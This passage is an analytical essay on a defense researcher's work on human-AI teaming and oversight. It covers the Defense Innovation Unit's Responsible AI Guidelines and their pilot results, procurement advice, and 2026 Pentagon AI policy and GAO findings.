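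Other designs have worked better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people took over the cases in which the AI had low confidence, and saw evidence the AI had gathered but not its reasoning or verdict. The combination reached 91.3%, against 87.7% for the AI alone. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) got 81.7% of answers right. The humans alone got little more than a third right, and using the best AI on each team for each question would have gotten about three quarters right. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes mixed groups that beat both doctors and AI systems because doctors and AI made different errors. Those groups pooled several independent diagnoses, though, which is quite different from asking one person to approve a machine's answer.

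*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why the results vary, based on the AI's capability and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would never do worse than either alone, and would do better than both unless the AI's evidence already contained everything the person knew. But people can treat overlapping evidence as independent and so count it twice. When they do, the AI's capability and the amount of overlap determine whether the team, the person alone or the AI alone is most accurate.

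Smith's override isn't worth much unless the operator has evidence independent of the detector's input. In the fog, an operator who looks at the same camera image as the detector adds very little, however carefully she looks. Radar, or a call from someone on the road, would give her a reason to disagree.

Her rule about final decisions doesn't rest on accuracy alone. A country may want a person to be accountable for every killing even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes. But if a real system had figures like Tong's, the rule would lead to more mistakes, and the people who adopted it should know how many.

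### What are people still better at?

Smith's 2024 keynote repeats, unchanged, the list of things humans are "(still) better" at from her 2022 government talk. Besides judgment and socio-political nuance, the list includes exposing bias, recognizing bias, identifying downstream impacts, responding to change, and taking context into consideration. She cites a 2022 conference paper she wrote with Amanda Muller, "Perceptions of Function Allocation between Humans and AI-Enabled Systems". As its title indicates, the paper studied perceptions, which are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of human and machine performance.

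Paul Fitts drew up a famous list of this kind in the 1950s. In 2002, the researchers Dekker and Woods mocked such lists in a paper called "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?" (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that automation changes the human's work instead of simply taking over part of it. Smith cites the paper on the slide just before her own list, and she also uses Dekker and Woods's test of a good machine teammate.

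Results from Xu and colleagues provide a partial check on the claim that humans are better at judgment. GPT-5-mini beat the majority answer of the human participants on eight of nine sets of questions. On questions about long texts, which test at least one kind of context, it scored 80.6% against their 61.1%. The humans did better only on detecting deception, by 83.3% to 81.7%, a difference of one question out of 60. The participants were members of the public answering test questions, and none of the questions measured socio-political nuance or the downstream effects of a decision. An experienced intelligence officer might do much better. But even this limited evidence shows that the claim is too broad, and "judgment" is too vague a term for a team to use when dividing up the work.

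People's advantage in "taking context into consideration" is easiest to defend if it means they have information that the machine doesn't. An officer who knows that a market opens on a certain road every Thursday can correct a system that only has data from other days. That advantage disappears once somebody adds the market to the system's data, so a team would have to keep checking which facts only its people know.

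## What has her work contributed to defense and government programs?

Most of Smith's ideas about teaming and control have reached the Pentagon through documents she co-wrote. She wrote the best known, the Defense Innovation Unit's Responsible AI Guidelines, with four co-authors. More recently, she has worked on how the Pentagon buys AI. Her institute also runs related programs in which her role is smaller or unclear.

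### Three pillars and a white paper

AI engineering is the SEI's name for its work on practices and tools that help organizations deploy AI well. *Human-Centered AI* (Van Deusen and Dzombak, 2021), a slide presentation by two of Smith's colleagues, sets out its three pillars. Scalable AI can keep up with the size, speed and complexity of a mission. Robust and secure AI works reliably under uncertainty or threat. Human-centered AI works with and for people.

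The presenters complained that most work in the field was "a race to AI capability". They pointed to a database of 74 AI incidents and three kinds of failure behind them: systems did not do what their designers or operators really wanted, became unsafe when their surroundings changed, or could not be properly monitored or controlled. Human-centered work can help most with the first and third, which depend on what people want from a system and what they can see of it.

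Smith co-wrote the SEI's 2021 white paper, also called "Human-Centered AI", which divides that pillar into three areas. The first is understanding the context of use and sensing when it changes. For the vehicle detector in fog, the context includes the weather. The second is scoping human-machine teaming, or working out how far people and the machine should depend on each other. The third is critical oversight, in which a team keeps questioning what its system does and whom it could hurt.

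These areas are more a research agenda than a method. Van Deusen and Dzombak listed the lack of oversight guidelines as an open problem and referred their audience to Smith's checklist in the meantime. They also repeated her rule on appeals and overrides.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) dates from 2015 and helps the military use commercial technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit publishes ethical AI guidelines* (2021). It pays companies to build prototypes. In March 2020, a month after the Pentagon adopted its five AI principles, DIU began working out how to apply the principles to those projects.

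DIU released its Responsible AI Guidelines on November 15, 2021. Jared Dunnmon, DIU's technical director for AI, said that his team had spent 18 months working with SEI researchers, consulting people in industry, government and universities, and testing the guidelines. Vergun, in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, also reported that DIU intended them for its own programs. The slides by Van Deusen and Dzombak credit the accompanying report to Dunnmon, Bryce Goodman, Peter Kirechu, Smith and Van Deusen, but the byline does not show which parts Smith wrote.

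The guidelines come with three worksheets, one for each stage of a project. During planning, the team defines the task, the measures of success and a baseline that the AI has to beat. The team identifies who owns the data and where it came from, who will use the system, whom it could affect, and who is responsible for the mission. It estimates how likely and serious the possible harms are, and decides how to return to the previous way of working if something goes wrong.

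During development, the team plans for attempts to manipulate the data or outputs, and decides who may approve changes and how people will monitor and audit the system. After deployment, it keeps checking that the task and data still match the plan and that no new harms have appeared.

Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines* describes the guidelines as a map of questions and if-then scenarios. A team without a good answer is supposed to deal with the problem before moving on, and may conclude that AI is the wrong tool, but nothing stops the project automatically. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* says that a contract may require a company to complete a worksheet to DIU's satisfaction. The process can succeed with issues unresolved, as long as the team has raised and documented them. A project could therefore go ahead even if its worksheet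 records a serious danger.

DIU's 2021 report included two case studies. Quantifind, a company that used DIU's guidelines on its own prototype, names them in *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department’s “Ethical Principles for AI”* as a healthcare project and "Countering Foreign Malign Influence". It lists Google, Jenoptik and Enlitic as technology partners on the healthcare project, which was meant to help military doctors find disease in medical images.

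An example with invented numbers shows how the worksheets would apply to a tool that detects tumors. Suppose doctors working alone find 90 of every 100 tumors, which is the baseline. Even if the tool finds 92 by itself, the hospital can't tell whether it improves on the baseline without knowing how many tumors doctors find when they use it and how many healthy patients they send for a biopsy. The team also has to ask whether the training images came from similar patients and scanners. During development, the team decides what the doctor will see and who has to approve a retrained version. Suppose that a year after deployment, the hospital buys a new scanner, and doctors using the tool find only 88 of every 100 tumors. The hospital will notice the drop only if someone is measuring their results, and it needs a way to return to working without the tool.

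There is little evidence that the guidelines helped. At the launch, Dunnmon listed aims such as speeding up programs by clarifying goals, increasing confidence in how people develop and test AI systems, and helping avoid bad outcomes. Dunnmon and Smith later presented almost the same list as achievements in a statement for Emerj's business readers, but they gave no figures and no comparison with projects that had not used the guidelines.

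### What DIU learned from using them

The 2022 review is more informative, partly because DIU was frank about what had gone badly. DIU published it under its own name, so the findings are the unit's, not Smith's. Eleven technology vendors piloted the guidelines that year.

Some vendors began with answers so short that DIU could not tell whether the program complied. Others were unsure whether the guidelines were law and consulted their lawyers. One vendor was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared giving away its algorithm. DIU promised confidentiality and asked for a description of the vendor's metrics instead of its source code. At least in this case, that was enough for the buyer to learn something about bias without seeing the code. The result is useful for Smith's approach, since she also wants vendors to be open about where a system came from and what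 its limits are.

DIU estimated that each worksheet would take roughly two to six hours, or 6 to 18 hours for all three, though a risky project could take much longer. That is a short time by defense contracting standards, but each project also had a program manager, a technical specialist, and a support team with technical and ethical expertise. DIU called the demand for people "considerable" even though it had tried to keep the process light. An office without such specialists would find it harder to get the same results.

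The review also found a correlation between a company's grasp of responsible AI and its overall performance. DIU suggested treating a company's responsible-AI strategy as a sign of technical competence when choosing between bids. It published no numbers for the correlation, which doesn't show that the worksheets improved anyone's work. A well-run company would probably both fill in a worksheet well and build a good product.

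Monitoring after deployment was the weakest part. The department often lacked the people or tools to check vendors' systems, so it relied on vendors to check their own, and its customers rarely set money aside for monitoring. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defense enterprise had yet audited an AI system in use. DIU's experience fits Smith's earlier warning, in her essay for designers, that teams put the least effort into maintenance.

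DIU responded with updated worksheets and workshop materials about an imaginary pizza-delivery drone. It recommended that contracts include the responsible-AI work from the start so that vendors could plan and price it. It also wanted the Pentagon to create a short screening tool to sort projects by risk, because using the same process for every project was too much for some and perhaps too little for others. Smith had accepted a similar first check in her 2020 podcast interview.

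### Wider use, and a center for measuring trust

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) later drew on the DIU guidelines for its Responsible AI Toolkit, a web application that project teams can use to identify and track how well they follow the department's principles. The Department of Defense's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* lists the guidelines and their worksheets among the toolkit's sources, along with a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and more than 70 other tools. Smith therefore contributed to the toolkit indirectly, through the guidelines.

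Her connection with the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation is less clear. The SEI and the Pentagon's research and engineering office started the center in 2023 to develop ways of testing whether operators' trust is calibrated. In 2025 it produced a guidebook for people who develop and test lethal autonomous weapons. Smith uses the same vocabulary as the guidebook, but this isn't enough to show that she helped write it. Her biography in a 2026 conference paper credits her with the DIU guidelines and mentions neither the center nor the guidebook.

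### Advice for buyers

By 2025 Smith had turned to procurement. In a symposium paper that year, she argued that existing guidance for defense buyers was a strong foundation but not sufficient for AI. In August she published a post on the SEI's blog with Patrice Rishel, Brigid O'Hearn and Rita Creel, "Artificial Intelligence in National Security: Acquisition and Integration". It came out of an SEI workshop where participants shared practices they had found useful. In *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* (2026), O'Hearn, Smith and Creel repeat the advice and call it a starter set that needs more work.

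They tell buyers to begin with the mission and to accept that AI may not be the best answer. For example, a chatbot that gives personnel access to military doctrine carries a lot of irrelevant information from its training and may be slower than other options, even though it is the obvious choice. They also warn buyers to choose data that fits the operational setting, allow time to clean it, and protect it, because an AI system with access to a shared repository could leak classified material.

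Smith and her coauthors say vendors should be able to explain how they trained a model, what data it uses, how it makes decisions, and when they will update it. They tell buyers to disregard any system that a vendor describes as a black box. They also favor modular systems that a program can remove easily, and a small trial with warfighters in realistic conditions before the program signs a contract. After that, people need to keep watching for errors and have a plan for when the model fails.

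Much of this is Smith's older advice, adapted for buyers. The black-box rule is the hardest to follow, because a vendor can describe how it trained a large language model without being able to explain a particular answer. A strict reading would therefore exclude most of the best models now available, while a looser reading that accepts a general description would allow almost everything. The trial is more useful because it tests what the system does for its users, even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

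The list records what experienced people recommend, and the workshop did not test whether programs that follow it buy better systems.

### Where Pentagon policy stands in late 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy that put speed first. It neither mentions nor rescinds the 2020 principles. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy, so the principles survive in a weaker position. In an October report, GAO still treated them as the basis of the department's approach.

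Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted a similar gap on human control. The strategy requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", but keeps the department's stated preference for meaningful human control. Commanders could interpret that preference differently, or ignore it. The new contract language is compatible with Smith's rule that a person must answer for serious decisions, but does not enforce it.

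Other parts of the strategy conflict more directly with her advice. In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth demanded the ability to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A team would struggle to run a realistic trial with warfighters in that time unless it had prepared the trial before the model came out. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Future funding will depend mainly on a system's usage and its contribution to the mission. Smith also wants to measure usage, but heavy use of a bad system is a symptom of overtrust, and under this rule it could help the system get more funding.

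Hegseth agrees with Smith and her co-authors on some points. He wants modular systems, as they do, and he wants developers to get feedback from operators within days.

The offices that support responsible AI have meanwhile shrunk or stalled. By February 2026, the CDAO had filled three of the ten responsible-AI positions it was authorized to fill. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a little-known website's summary of the GAO report, adds that the department's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the department's 2022 implementation plan were incomplete. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on the council and staffing but had not carried them out by October 22, according to NPR.

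GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six commitments from a 2021 memo that builds on the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, the same weakness DIU had found four years earlier. Ten projects are too few to represent the hundreds in the department, and some were at an early stage.

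The toolkit still appears to be in use, but not everywhere. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, where some of the most dangerous systems presumably operate. An Air Force respondent said that vendors' proprietary models were not transparent about data and algorithms, so the advice to avoid black boxes has not solved that problem. The clearest figure on actual use of the DIU worksheets is still the 2022 count of 11 vendors.

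The department can make AI guidance binding when it wants to. On October 20, 2026, its contracting policy chief issued templates to ensure that the language models it buys are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump’s ‘truth-seeking’* that compliance with the underlying White House directives is mandatory. The templates include standard text for solicitations and contracts, and tell vendors what documents to provide. In 2022, DIU had recommended much the same approach for responsible AI. Some of the new requirements would fit under Smith's theme of honesty, such as answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. The neutrality requirement concerns political content and has little to do with whether a soldier can understand or stop a system.

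### Voluntary rules and military legitimacy

When the DIU guidelines came out, a DIU spokesperson told VentureBeat that they were "highly prescriptive and rooted in action", unlike most ethics guidelines (*AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies*, 2021). A year later, DIU's review classed them as program recommendations, not legal requirements. Both descriptions are fair, because the guidelines specify what a team must discuss and write down but leave the final decision open. Critics of this kind of guidance can point out that nobody has to follow it, although a contract can make the discussion and documentation binding.

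DIU made this choice because it wanted vendors to admit weaknesses without fear of legal or contractual trouble, and it recommended safeguards for those who did. The hazard-analysis interviews that Smith helped conduct suggest that this fear is real. But a vendor's candor in the worksheets protects people only if an official acts on it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, made a related point when she told NPR that the department's tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Many AI researchers and international organizations want strict regulation of AI in weapons instead.

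Another objection is that responsible-AI guidance makes military AI respectable and so helps the Pentagon get more of it. The department openly wants this. According to GAO, the department's 2022 plan presents responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. The guidelines plainly had some marketing value too. Quantifind's co-founder, John Stockton, said that they showed promise for accelerating adoption and had also served the company well outside government.

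Dunnmon and Smith did not answer this objection directly in their statement for Emerj. They said the guidelines helped commercial companies understand how the Pentagon's principles applied to their work, and that the process had helped avoid bad outcomes. They mentioned pilot projects in predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chains. Their reply is good enough for a tool that predicts when an engine will fail, because few people object to the military maintaining its engines safely. It is much less convincing for a system that recommends targets. The worksheets let a team decide that AI is the wrong tool for a mission, but mostly don't prompt the team to question the mission itself.
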